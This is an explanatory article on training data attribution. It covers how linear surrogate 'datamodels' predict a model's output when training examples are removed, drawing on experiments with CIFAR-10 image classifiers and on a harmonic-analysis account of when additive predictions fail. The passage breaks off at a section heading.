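# Surrogate models that predict how a model's output changes when training data is removed

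## What it means to predict the effect of removing training data

A learning algorithm adjusts a machine-learning model's parameters until the model performs well on a training set of examples, such as photographs or sentences. Changing the training set changes the resulting model, though rarely in a way that anyone can predict by inspecting the data. Training data attribution is the study of how training data affects a model's behaviour. One of its central problems is to predict, without retraining the model, what it would do if certain examples had been missing.

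*How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) gives the example of a model that is trained on an artist's work and later generates something that resembles it. To find out whether training on the work caused the resemblance, we need to know how probable that output would have been if the model had been trained on everything except the artist's work.

Three groups want such forecasts. Interpretability researchers want to trace a behaviour to its source. For example, *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) looked for the training examples of bad advice that made language models give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Teams that build large models want help selecting data, because they must choose among candidate collections of text before they commit to the full training run (*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, 2026).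 Companies that receive deletion requests want to know what a model would be like without the data in question, because Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people request the erasure of unlawfully processed personal data. Velli (2024) notes that such erasure may be technically complex for AI models.

### The notation

The training set S contains n examples, and S' is any subset of S. The inclusion vector z is a list of n numbers, with a 1 for each example in S' and a 0 for each example left out. With four training examples, z = (1, 0, 1, 1) represents the subset that lacks only the second.

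The target example is a fixed input on which we measure the model's output, such as a photograph from a test set or a question put to a language model. The true outcome f(S') is the number we get by training a model on S' and measuring its output on the target example. Everything else about training, such as the model's architecture and the learning rate, stays the same for every subset.

This set-up follows *Datamodels* (2022), in which Ilyas, Park and colleagues deliberately left open which number to measure. It can be the model's loss, a standard measure of error. For image classifiers, they preferred the margin, which is the model's score for the correct class minus its highest score for a wrong class. Recording only whether the classifier was right would have discarded information about its confidence.

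Now take a set R of examples out of S. The leave-subset-out effect is

f(S) − f(S without R).

If the output is a margin, a positive effect means that the examples in R were helping the model classify the target correctly, and a negative effect means that they were hindering it. When R contains a single example, the effect is usually called the leave-one-out effect.

### Why retraining cannot answer every question

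For any one R, the direct method is to retrain the model on the remaining examples. The difficulty is the number of possible choices of R. Each example is either in a subset or out of it, so n examples have 2 to the power n subsets. Four examples have 16 subsets, and twenty have more than a million. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 small training photographs, the number of subsets has more than 15,000 digits.

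Even if we consider only small removals, there are too many to test each one by retraining. On a machine with eight graphics processors, Ilyas and colleagues could train about 40,000 small classifiers a day, each on half of CIFAR-10. At that speed, testing the removal of each photograph individually would take little more than a day, but testing every pair would take about 85 years. Removing all the work of one artist could involve far more than two images.

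Those are also very small models. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $500 million of its 2024 computing budget on the final training runs for released models such as GPT-4.5. *Under the Influence* (2026) observes that retraining a large language model even once per training example is infeasible.

### Training noise

A second complication affects even the removals that are practical to carry out. Training the same architecture twice on the same data generally gives two different models, because most networks start from random parameter values and most training procedures feed in the examples in a random order. A number called the seed determines these random choices. Training noise is the variation in output between models that differ only in their seeds.

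The change in output after a single retraining therefore reflects both the removal and randomness in training. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) traced variation in the true effects of removal to initialisation and batch composition. *f-INE* (2025) showed that the influence scores of existing methods were also inconsistent across random seeds.

Researchers usually train several models on each subset S' with different random seeds and average their outputs to estimate f(S'), the expected output over seeds. The output of a single run equals f(S') plus an error that is zero on average, and averaging k independent runs divides the variance of that error by k.

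The number of runs needed depends on the ratio of noise to signal, which varies widely. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) trained models on random halves of three datasets. They divided the variance due to seeds by the variance in expected output due to the choice of subset. The median ratio over target examples was 3.43 for image classifiers on CIFAR-10, 0.19 for a language model on QNLI (a sentence-classification task), and 0.39 for another on WikiText-2 (encyclopedia text).

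With a ratio of 3.43, the choice of data accounts for less than a quarter of the variation between single runs. Averaging five seeds raises its share to about 59%, and averaging a hundred, as Ilyas and colleagues did when they checked their predictions, raises it to about 97%. Part of the gap between the datasets is probably because the image classifiers started from random parameters, while both language models started from an already trained network. Removing a handful of examples usually changes the output far less than removing half the data, but the noise does not shrink in proportion, so measuring small effects takes many more seeds.

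Removing a training point can also change how much predictions vary between runs. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) reports a small synthetic regression task in which removing one point shifted the mean prediction only modestly but sharply increased the spread across runs. Ranking points by mean effect would miss this one, though it matters to someone who cares about reliability.

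*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) instead fixes every random choice, so that each subset leads to exactly one model. The function f then describes what one particular model would have been like had its data been different. This is closer to what the artist wants to know than how the learning algorithm tends to behave across fresh runs, which is what f describes with averaging. Fixing the seed also removes an unavoidable source of error, because when seeds vary, no function of the data alone can predict the part of the output that comes from the seed.

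### Surrogates and additivity

Engineers have long replaced slow simulations with fast approximations, called surrogates, that they fit to a limited number of real runs. Here the slow process is training a model on a subset S' of the data and measuring its output, f(S'). The surrogate is a function g that should approximate f(S') for subsets on which nobody has trained a model.

Ilyas and colleagues pointed out that finding g is an ordinary supervised-learning problem. Researchers draw many subsets of S, usually at random and all of the same size, then train a model on each and record its output on the target. The subsets, written as inclusion vectors, are the inputs, and the recorded outputs are the labels. Researchers fit g to these pairs and test it on held-out subsets. Nearly all the computation happens before the first prediction, and predicting the effect of each new removal then takes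 a few additions.

*Datamodel* is their name for a surrogate that takes only the inclusion vector and predicts the output on one target example. It has no access to what the examples contain, only to which of them are present. In its simplest form, the linear datamodel, which they fitted to hundreds of thousands of image classifiers, each training example has one fixed weight:

g(z) = θ₀ + θ₁z₁ + θ₂z₂ + … + θₙzₙ.

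The constant θ₀ is a baseline. Taking example j out lowers the prediction by θⱼ, whatever else is in the training set.

*Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) includes a small case with 455 training examples. The researchers drew 1,000 subsets of 430 examples, trained a model on each, and fit the surrogate's weights by ordinary linear regression. For comparison, they also removed each example individually and retrained. The surrogate took more than twice as many training runs as the individual removals, but its weights came from removing 25 examples at a time.

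A linear datamodel assumes additivity, meaning that the effect of removing a group of training examples is the sum of the effects of removing each one. Suppose there are four training photographs, the output is the margin on a fifth, and the fitted datamodel has a baseline of 1.0 and weights of 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.3. With all four included, the predicted margin is 1.0 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 2.5. The weights of photographs 1 and 4 sum to 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, so removing both should lower the margin by 0.5, to 2.0.

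Now suppose that photographs 2 and 3 are copies of each other. Having either one adds 1.0 to the true margin, and adding the other has no further effect. The true baseline is 0.75, and the other two photographs are unchanged. Least-squares regression on all 16 subsets then gives exactly the weights above, and the predictions compare with the truth as follows.

| Removed | Inclusion vector afterwards | Predicted effect | True effect |
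|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 1, 1) | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | (1, 1, 0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Removing either copy alone does nothing, but removing both lowers the output by a full point. The true effects are therefore not additive, and this departure from additivity is called an interaction. The regression has split the credit between the copies, which happens to give the right answer for the pair but the wrong one for each copy alone. Adding up the two exact leave-one-out effects would wrongly predict that removing both copies does nothing. In the opposite kind of interaction, examples help only in combination. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) studies questions that a model can answer only if several separate facts were all in its training data.

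People tolerate additivity because it makes hard searches easy. Finding the 100 examples whose joint removal would change an output most would in principle require comparing every group of 100. Under additivity, it only requires taking the 100 examples with the largest scores. One drawback, according to *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026), is that additivity over-counts near-duplicates.

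Influence functions are an older, calculus-based way to estimate the effect of removing a training example without retraining. An influence function is the rate at which an output changes as the example's weight varies slightly, and multiplying that rate by the example's full weight gives the estimate. But slightly reweighting an example is a different intervention from removing it. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) computed the exact effects of removing and of upweighting training examples for a simple classifier of clothing images. The rankings of the examples by these two effects diverged as the size of the reweighting changed.

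### Four kinds of generalisation

A surrogate is useful only for cases outside the data it was fitted to. It may need to generalise to new random subsets, to deliberately chosen removals, to new training or target examples, or to other models. Good results on one of these are weak evidence about the others.

The easiest test uses new random subsets of the training data. These come from the same distribution as the subsets used to fit the surrogate, so this is the ordinary held-out test of supervised learning.

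A chosen removal is a set that someone picks for a reason, such as all the photographs by one person or all the documents on one subject. Random subsets almost never leave out a whole group like this. If a training set contains 200 pictures of the same building, a random half will contain about 100 of them, so the surrogate will have no data on what happens when all 200 are gone. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that their datamodels were not guaranteed in advance to work on chosen removals, and tested this separately. Gunn's objection to additivity is strongest for such sets, because predicting the effect of removing many closely related examples is among the most important uses of a surrogate, and random removals may provide little evidence about that effect.

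A datamodel has one weight for each member of S, so it has no weight for a photograph added to the collection later. The weights are also fitted to a single target example. Each new target needs its own fit, although the same pool of trained models can supply the outputs for any number of targets. To make predictions about an unfamiliar example without new training runs, a surrogate must take some description of the example's contents as input.

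Retraining takes the least compute on small models, but the questions are often about large ones, so it matters whether predictions transfer between models. Paulo and colleagues tested this kind of transfer using scores computed from gradients rather than surrogates fitted to retrained models, though both face the same difficulty. They used the scores to decide which examples of bad advice to filter out, then retrained with 12 seeds for each filtered set. Scores from one family of language models carried over to others, but filtering worked best on the model used to compute them, and the most influential examples differed between model families and sizes.

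## A linear surrogate fitted to hundreds of thousands of image classifiers

In 2022, Ilyas and colleagues showed on a large scale that a linear datamodel could predict the outcome of training a neural network. They worked with small image classifiers, starting with 5,000 trained models from Vitaly Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang, who had been studying a narrower question.

### Single-example effects from shared training runs

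*What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) examines why neural networks memorise odd and mislabelled training examples. Feldman had suggested that rare cases together make up a large part of most datasets, so memorising them would improve test accuracy. For example, a network that memorises the only training photograph of an unusual bee would do better on a similar bee in the test set. To test this, Feldman and Zhang needed the leave-one-out effect of each training example j on each test example, which is how much removing j from the training set changes the chance of a correct answer. Measuring this directly requires retraining the network many times without each j, which takes millions of training runs for 50,000 training examples and a standard error below 0.1.

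Feldman and Zhang instead used every run to estimate the effect of every training example, so the number of runs no longer grows with the number of examples. They drew thousands of random subsets, each with 70% of the training set, and trained one network on each. For any example j, about 70% of the networks had trained with it and 30% without it. To estimate j's effect on a test example, they took the share of networks trained with j that classify the test example correctly and subtracted the corresponding share for networks trained without j.

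The estimate describes what j adds, on average, to a random 70% of the data, rather than what it adds to the full set. Larger subsets would bring these two quantities closer, but would leave fewer networks trained without j.

Feldman and Zhang proved that with T networks the expected squared error is at most

1/(pT) + 1/((1 − p)T) + e^(−pT/16)/2,

where p is the smaller of the share of examples included and the share left out, here 0.3. They trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and 2,000 on the much larger ImageNet collection. For 4,000 networks the bound comes to about 0.0012, which corresponds to a typical error of no more than 0.035 in the chance of a correct answer.

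The estimates were precise enough to find strong links between individual images. In 1,015 pairs of images from CIFAR-100 and 1,641 from ImageNet, a memorised training image raised the chance of a correct answer on a test image of the same class by at least 0.15. Effects above 0.4 almost always came from near-duplicates or from photographs taken in the same session. Retraining also confirmed the links in CIFAR-100. When all the training images in those pairs were removed, accuracy on the affected test images fell from 72.1% to 45.4%.

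Feldman and Zhang tried to save time by training a network once on all the data and then retraining only its last layer on each subset. This was 720 times faster, but it found only 38 training images with substantial memorisation, compared with 18,099 under full retraining. Most of the memorisation happened in the lower layers, which had already been trained on every image, so simulating a removal faithfully required retraining the whole network from scratch each time.

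### From subsets to weights

Ilyas and colleagues aimed to predict the output of a network trained on any subset of the training set, a harder goal than ranking single examples. They drew random subsets, each containing a share α of the training set (the sampling fraction), trained a network from scratch on each, and recorded its margin on the target. They set some subsets aside for validation and testing, and fitted the surrogate's weights to the rest by sparse linear regression.

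The margin preserves information about confidence, but they also had statistical reasons for choosing it. Over 30% of the CIFAR-10 test images were either always right or always wrong across all the models they trained, so correctness would have given the regression no variation to fit for those images. They also trained 200 networks on a single subset to compare how four outputs varied across seeds. Only the margin's distribution came close to a bell curve, and least squares works best when the noise follows one.

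With m subsets, the regression chooses the weights θ that minimise

(1/m) Σᵢ (θ₀ + θ·zᵢ − yᵢ)² + λ Σⱼ |θⱼ|.

Here zᵢ is the inclusion vector of the i-th subset, yᵢ is the margin of the network trained on it, and θ·zᵢ is the sum of the weights of the examples in that subset. The first term is the average squared error of the predictions. The second, the L1 penalty, is λ times the sum of the weights' absolute values. A weight stays nonzero only if it reduces the squared error by more than it adds to the penalty, so most weights end up at exactly zero. Statisticians call this kind of regression the lasso. It suits the problem if the margin on a picture of a boat depends on a modest number of the 50,000 training images, as Ilyas and colleagues expected.

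The best λ differs between targets, so for each target they tried 100 values and kept the one whose surrogate predicted best on 50,000 validation models. They then refitted the weights using all the models.

### One pool of models for every target

Each of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images needs its own datamodel, but the same training runs can be used for all of them, and evaluating a trained network on another image takes a tiny fraction of a second. Ilyas and colleagues therefore trained one pool of networks for each value of α and recorded the margin of every network on every image. They could then discard the networks and keep two tables, one of the examples in each subset and one of the margins.

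They also used the same pool of networks to fit a datamodel for each of the 50,000 training images. For each target image, they excluded the networks that had trained on it, since otherwise the regression would have mixed the effect of the other images with the effect of training on the target.

They did the same for a second dataset, Functional Map of the World (FMoW), using 21,404 satellite photographs labelled by land use. They trained about four million networks in all. The accuracies and GPU times below are for CIFAR-10.

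| α | CIFAR-10 networks | Accuracy | Approximate GPU-hours | FMoW networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,500,000 | 71.6% | 1,400 | none |
| 0.2 | 750,000 | 81.6% | 1,400 | 375,000 |
| 0.5 | 300,000 | 89.6% | 1,400 | 150,000 |
| 0.75 | 600,000 | 91.8% | 4,250 | 300,000 |

The GPU-hours are calculated from one published timing. At α = 0.5, a CIFAR-10 network took 17 seconds to train on one Nvidia A100 GPU. At that speed, training 300,000 networks takes about 1,417 GPU-hours, which is 59 days on one GPU or a little over a week on eight. The other rows assume that training time is proportional to subset size, which is reasonable because every network made the same number of passes over its data. Fixed overheads would raise the figures for small subsets. If each network at α = 0.1 had also taken 17 seconds, training that pool would have taken about 7,100 GPU-hours.

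Fitting the regressions was also a bottleneck. Standard regression software either ran out of memory or failed to finish in a reasonable time, and the first solver that worked needed several GPU-hours for each datamodel. Even at two GPU-hours each, fitting datamodels for the 10,000 test images would have taken 14 times as much compute as training the 300,000 networks. Ilyas and colleagues rewrote the solver so that it fitted the datamodels for the whole test set in one pass.

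A week on eight processors is enough only because these networks train in seconds. For a model that needs one GPU-day per subset, 300,000 runs would take more than 800 GPU-years. One response is to fit the surrogate on small models and use it to choose data for large ones. This works only to the extent that training data affects both in the same way, a question Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) studied in *Small-to-Large Generalization*. Another response is to reuse existing runs. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) released the subsets, margins and fitted weights in *datamodels data*.

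### Predictions for new random subsets

To test the datamodels, Ilyas and colleagues drew new random halves of CIFAR-10, trained 100 networks on each and averaged the margins. The correlation between predicted and actual average margins was above 0.99.

That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because it pools all the target images. Some images are easy and have high margins whatever the training subset, while others are hard, so a surrogate that predicted only each image's usual margin would already score well. Ilyas and colleagues also plotted three randomly chosen targets separately, and the predictions still followed the outcomes closely for each one, which is only possible if the datamodel gets the effect of the subset right.

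In another comparison, Ilyas and colleagues measured the rank correlation between predictions and outputs for each target, then averaged over targets. They started with Feldman and Zhang's estimates, which are a form of linear datamodel. With random halves and an unlimited number of runs, the difference between the two shares of correct answers equals, up to a scale factor, the weight from an ordinary least-squares fit to right and wrong answers. They then changed one part of the method at a time.

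| Method | Networks | Output fitted | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 25,000 | Right or wrong | 0.028 |
| Difference of averages | 100,000 | Right or wrong | 0.053 |
| Difference of averages | 100,000 | Margin | 0.213 |
| Regression with L1 penalty | 100,000 | Margin | 0.320 |

Switching from right-or-wrong answers to margins quadrupled the correlation, and the penalised regression raised it by another 50%. Even the best correlation is far below 0.99, but these correlations appear to be with single training runs, whose outputs contain all the training noise. At the noise-to-signal ratio of 3.43 that Vary and colleagues found for CIFAR-10, even a perfect forecast of the average outcome would correlate with single runs at only about 0.48. By this rough estimate, a datamodel fitted to 100,000 networks achieved about two-thirds of the correlation that a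 perfect forecast would.

The penalty mattered more than the number of networks. Without it, datamodels fitted to 300,000 networks had a larger error on new subsets than datamodels fitted to 10,000 networks with the best λ, because the regression has 50,000 weights to estimate. As a rule of thumb, ordinary least squares with d weights and m noisy observations adds an error of d/(m − d) times the noise variance, which is 20% of the noise variance for 300,000 networks. If the noise variance is 3.43 times the variance caused by the choice of subset, the added error is about 69% of the variance the datamodel is meant to predict. The penalty avoids most of that error by setting most of the weights to zero.

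### Predictions for chosen removals

A chosen removal from the full training set differs from the random subsets behind the fit both in which images are missing and in how much data remains. Ilyas and colleagues tested such removals for 300 CIFAR-10 test images and 100 FMoW test images. For each target they picked the images to remove in five ways:

- the images with the largest positive datamodel weights;
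- the images with the most negative datamodel weights;
- the images with the highest influence-function scores, computed from the last layer of the network;
- the images with the highest scores under TracIn, a method that adds up the similarity between the target's gradient and a training example's gradient at several points during training;
- the images closest to the target in the network's internal representation.

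Ilyas and colleagues removed between 10 and 1,280 images from CIFAR-10, or up to 2.6% of the training set, and up to 640 from FMoW. For each removal, they retrained up to 20 networks and compared their average margin with that of networks trained on the full training set.

The Pearson correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.96 on CIFAR-10, using the datamodels with α = 0.5, and 0.90 on FMoW, using α = 0.75. The rank correlations were 0.98 and 0.94. These figures pool targets and removals of very different sizes, and a wide spread of effects makes a high correlation easier to reach. But the correlation was even higher within each of the five ways of choosing what to remove, so the result does not depend on telling large-weight removals from the rest. Correlation also does not measure whether the predictions have the right scale, and it would be the same if every prediction were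 half the true effect.

Ilyas and colleagues then looked for cases where the predictions failed. When they removed up to 10,240 images, a fifth of the training set, the predictions became less exact, but the overall correlation stayed high. Removing up to 2,560 images whose weights were all zero had a negligible effect, as the datamodels predicted. When they removed images that influence functions or TracIn had marked as harmful to the target, the correlation dropped but remained high, and the effects were much smaller. The predictions also applied, with some loss of accuracy, to ResNet-18, a larger network that was not used in the fit.

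The researchers also tested removing groups of training images that mattered to many targets at once. To find these groups, they treated each image's list of weights as a description of the image, found the main directions in which these descriptions varied, and selected the training images at the extremes of a direction. The datamodels also predicted the effects of these removals well.

All of these groups came from an algorithm's scores, not from categories a person would name, such as every photograph from one source or every image of one kind of aircraft. The results are good evidence that datamodels can predict the effect of removing a few hundred images that resemble the target, but weaker evidence that they can predict the effect of a deletion request, where the group is defined by who owns the data and may contain many interchangeable images.

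### Finding the smallest removal that changes a prediction

A cheap predictor of removals makes it possible to search through them. Ilyas and colleagues asked how few training images one has to remove before networks misclassify a given target on average, meaning that the average margin falls below zero. They called the smallest such set the target's data support. Under additivity, the best candidate set of size k is the k images with the largest weights, so the search runs as follows:

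1. Remove the 10 images with the largest weights, retrain 20 networks and average their margins on the target.
2. Repeat with 20, 40, 80 and so on, up to 1,280 images.
3. Fit a curve through the average margins that never rises as k grows, and read off the k at which it crosses zero.
4. Increase that k by 20%.

Ilyas and colleagues added the last step after a check in which they removed exactly the number of images at which the curve crossed zero and trained new networks. On average, only 67% of the targets were misclassified. This is unsurprising because the expected margin at the zero crossing is close to zero, so small errors can push it either way. When they removed 20% more images, the share rose to 92%.

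The datamodel is thus used to choose candidate sets, and networks are retrained to test whether those sets work. Testing eight sizes with 20 networks each takes 160 networks per target, or 48,000 for 300 targets, which would add roughly a third to the GPU time of the α = 0.5 pool. Ilyas and colleagues also tried a shortcut that needs no retraining, in which they added up the largest weights until the sum exceeded the target's margin. These estimates correlated strongly with those from the full search.

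Many predictions depended on very few training images. For a fifth of the targets, removing fewer than 40 was enough to change the prediction. In one example from their conference slides, Ilyas and colleagues removed nine training images, and the classification of a photograph changed from "boat", with 71% confidence, to "airplane".

For half of the targets, Ilyas and colleagues gave two different numbers. Their introduction has "less than 200" images, while the section on the search has "250 images or less". Both passages equate the number with 0.4% of the training set, and 0.4% of 50,000 is 200. The July 2022 conference version repeats "less than 200" but misprints the share as 4%. Possibly one number includes the extra 20% and the other does not, since 200 plus 20% is 240. The safer figure is 250, or 0.5% of the training set, because it comes from the section that reports the experiment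 and remains true even if the correct number is below 200.

Both numbers are upper limits. The search finds a set large enough to flip the prediction, but a smaller set that the datamodel ranked badly might also flip it. When Ilyas and colleagues ran the same search with rankings from influence functions, TracIn or distances in the network's representation, even the best of these methods needed more than 600 removals to flip a fifth of the targets, against 40 for the datamodels. Mislabelling images had a larger effect than removing them. For half of the targets, giving 35 well-chosen training images the label of the target's most likely wrong class was enough to flip the prediction.

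Singla, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Efficient Baseline for Data Attribution on Images*, questioned whether the search needs so many trained networks. They used a single network that had learned to represent CIFAR-10 images without labels to rank the training images of the target's class by similarity to the target. They then repeated the search on 100 test images with the public datamodel weights from 300,000 networks, and with new datamodels fitted to smaller parts of the released data.

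Removing up to 1,280 training images chosen by the similarity ranking flipped 55% of the targets, compared with 31% for images chosen using datamodels fitted to 10,000 networks. Datamodels fitted to 300,000 networks still identified smaller sets than the similarity ranking did. The difference was small when labels were changed instead of images removed. Changing fewer than 30 labels flipped 47% of the targets with the similarity ranking and 50% with the datamodels fitted to 300,000 networks.

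Similarity is a strong alternative to datamodels for finding influential images, and representation distance did poorly in 2022 partly because of the choice of representation. Singla and colleagues found that features learned without labels usually worked better than features from an ordinary classifier, and that restricting the search to the target's own class was critical. But while a similarity score can rank images, a datamodel also estimates how far the margin will fall when those images are removed. Without retraining, that estimate is needed to tell whether a removal will matter.

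### How the sampling fraction changes the answer

A datamodel's weights depend on the size of the training subsets used to fit it. Apart from the effect of the penalty, the weight of example j approximates the average change in the margin from adding j to a random subset containing a fraction α of the data. If the training set contains examples very similar to j, that change depends on how many of them are already in the subset.

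Suppose a training set contains g exact copies of a photograph, and having at least one of them adds 1.0 to the margin. A given copy makes a difference only if all the others are absent, which happens with probability (1 − α)^(g−1). That probability is the copy's weight, so the surrogate predicts that removing all g copies will lower the margin by g(1 − α)^(g−1), but the true drop is always 1.0.

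| Copies | Predicted at α = 0.1 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 3.9 | 1.3 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 20 | 2.7 | 0.3 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 35 | 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

At α = 0.5, the prediction is exactly right for a pair and almost zero for ten copies, because a random half of the data almost always contains at least one of the ten. At α = 0.1, it is right for a group of about 35 and far too high for small groups. Real photographs overlap only partly, so the errors should be smaller, but larger groups of interchangeable examples still need a smaller α for their removal to be predicted well.

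Ilyas and colleagues reached this conclusion through a simulation in which they could compute every true effect. They fitted linear regressions to 125 artificial data points with 150 yes-or-no features, some present in a tenth of the points and others in up to half. To simulate a chosen removal, they removed all the points with a given feature. They built datamodels from a million random subsets and compared the predicted effects with the actual ones. Datamodels built with high values of α best predicted the effects of removing rare features, and those built with lower values best predicted the effects of removing common ones.

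The image datamodels behaved similarly. For one test photograph, the datamodel with α = 0.1 gave its largest weights to near-duplicates that the datamodel with α = 0.5 missed. For other photographs, the reverse was true. An unusual image that depends on two or three training examples needs a large α, because small subsets nearly always leave those examples out. The regression then tends to spread their effect over a broad group of loosely related images.

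A small α also makes the networks less accurate. The CIFAR-10 networks at α = 0.1 were right 71.6% of the time, compared with 93% for networks trained on all the data. Their datamodels therefore describe a much weaker classifier than the one whose behaviour people usually want to predict.

On the chosen removals, the datamodels at every α correlated strongly with the true effects, but each α did better on some kinds of removal than on others. Ilyas and colleagues could say whether to raise or lower α for larger or smaller groups, but they had no rule for choosing its value in advance. Someone interested in a particular kind of removal would have to retrain with a few such removals and see which datamodel's predictions came closest. Ilyas and colleagues also had no theory of why a sum of fixed weights should describe the training of a neural network, and they listed this as an open question.

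## Why adding up single effects works for random removals and can fail for chosen ones

In *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022) explained part of why a sum of fixed weights can describe the training of a neural network. They treated training as a black box that turns a subset of the data into a number, and studied it using the mathematics of functions with many yes-or-no inputs. Their explanation covers random removals, but the same mathematics shows how a surrogate can fit random subsets closely and still misjudge a chosen removal.

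The earlier example of duplicate photographs shows both cases. In the simplest version, the output f is 1 if the training set contains at least one of the two copies and 0 if it contains neither.

### Constants, single effects and interactions

Every function of the inclusion vector has exactly one expression as a constant, plus a multiple of each zᵢ, plus multiples of the products of two, three or more of them, as Heidari and colleagues prove. For the duplicates,

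f = z₁ + z₂ − z₁z₂.

The product z₁z₂ equals 1 only when the subset contains both copies, and subtracting it cancels the second copy's contribution. A function is additive when it has no product terms.

This expression is awkward for studying a surrogate's error because its terms overlap. Across random subsets, z₁z₂ tends to be high when z₁ is high, so a regression credits part of the interaction to the first copy alone. Saunshi and colleagues removed the overlap by rescaling the inputs. Suppose that each example enters a random subset independently with probability α. (Ilyas and colleagues fixed the size of their subsets instead, which makes little difference with thousands of examples.) Then define

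uᵢ = (zᵢ − α) / √(α(1 − α)).

Over random subsets, uᵢ has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and each product of different u's is uncorrelated with all the others. Any f is a constant c₀, plus a term cᵢuᵢ for each example, plus a term cᵢⱼuᵢuⱼ for each pair, and so on for larger groups. At α = 0.5, u is 1 for a photograph in the subset and −1 for one outside it, and the duplicates become

f = 0.75 + 0.25u₁ + 0.25u₂ − 0.25u₁u₂.

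Because the terms are uncorrelated, no combination of u₁ and u₂ can imitate u₁u₂. The best linear datamodel therefore keeps the constant and the single-example terms and drops the rest. Its average squared error on new random subsets is the sum of the squared coefficients of the terms it drops, which here is 0.25² = 0.0625. In the original notation, this datamodel is

g(z) = 0.25 + 0.5z₁ + 0.5z₂.

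Saunshi and colleagues proved that the same holds for any f and any α. They also proved that each weight θᵢ equals the average change in the output from adding example i to a random subset of the others. Ilyas and colleagues had shown this only for α = 0.5.

The L1 penalty moves each weight towards zero by λ/(2α(1 − α)), and any weight smaller than that becomes exactly zero. This can hide a redundant group completely. With ten copies of a photograph instead of two, each copy's weight at α = 0.5 is 1/512, so even a small penalty sets all ten weights to zero, although the output still depends on whether at least one copy remains.

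### A smaller error and a worse prediction

Each duplicate has a weight of 1 − α, so the surrogate's predictions for removals from the full set depend on the α used to fit it.

| Removed | True effect | Predicted at α = 0.5 | Predicted at α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Both copies | 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

At α = 0.9, the surrogate predicts the effect of removing either copy alone almost correctly, but it predicts only a fifth of the true effect of removing both.

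Yet the surrogate at α = 0.9 does better on the ordinary held-out test. Its average squared error on new random subsets is 0.0081, compared with 0.0625 at α = 0.5, because only 1% of random subsets at α = 0.9 lack both copies. For those subsets the surrogate predicts 0.81 when the true output is 0, which accounts for 81% of its total squared error. Deliberately removing both copies always produces such a subset, so the prediction is then always off by 0.81.

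### Measuring the error without fitting a surrogate

Splitting f into terms shows what a linear datamodel misses, but doesn't explain why it should miss so little when f comes from a neural network. Saunshi and colleagues address this using noise stability, which measures how similar the outputs are for two overlapping training subsets.

The normalised noise stability h(ρ) compares a model's outputs after training on two related random subsets. Each example's status (in or out) in the second subset is copied from the first with probability ρ and otherwise drawn afresh. The value of h(ρ) is the average product of the two outputs over many such pairs, divided by the average squared output. At ρ = 1 the subsets are identical, so h is 1, and at ρ = 0 they are independent. If each example is included with probability α = 0.5 and ρ = 0.1, the second subset contains on average 55% of the examples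 in the first.

Each uᵢ in one subset has a correlation of ρ with its counterpart in the other, so a product of k of them has a correlation of ρ to the power k. If B₀ is the squared constant, B₁ the sum of the squared single-example coefficients, B₂ the sum for pairs, and so on, then

h(ρ) = (B₀ + B₁ρ + B₂ρ² + …) / (B₀ + B₁ + B₂ + …).

When ρ is small, interactions add almost nothing to the top of this fraction but count in full at the bottom. A stability close to 1 therefore leaves little room for them. Let the normalised residual be the share of the bottom that comes from interactions, or equivalently the best linear datamodel's squared error divided by the average squared output. Every interaction involves at least two examples, so its contribution shrinks by a factor of ρ² or less, and h(ρ) can be at most 1 − (1 − ρ²) × the normalised residual. Rearranging gives the bound

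normalised residual ≤ (1 − h(ρ)) / (1 − ρ²).

Saunshi and colleagues expected h to be high for neural networks. Two overlapping subsets share some examples and differ in others, and with a large training set the differing examples should not change a model's behaviour on a test example very much. This is an intuition, not a theorem, but it can be tested.

For the duplicates at α = 0.5, h(0.1) is 0.7675 and the bound is 0.235, but the true normalised residual is 0.083. The bound is loose because one measurement at a small ρ cannot separate single effects from interactions. Measuring h at several values of ρ can separate them, since B₀, B₁ and B₂ are the coefficients of a polynomial in ρ. For the duplicates, h is 0.750, 0.7675 and 0.787 at ρ = 0, 0.1 and 0.2. The parabola through these points has a constant term of 0.750 and a slope of 0.167 at ρ = 0. Subtracting both from 1 leaves 0.083, the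 correct value.

Saunshi and colleagues proved that this method estimates the residual to within ε using a number of training runs proportional to 1/ε³, regardless of the number of training examples, n. Fitting and testing the datamodel may take a number proportional to n/ε², though fewer if only a small number of examples matter. The method avoids this dependence on n because it doesn't estimate the n individual weights. The estimated residual cannot predict the effect of any removal, but a researcher can use it to decide whether a linear surrogate is worth fitting.

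### Almost half of 1,000 photographs passed

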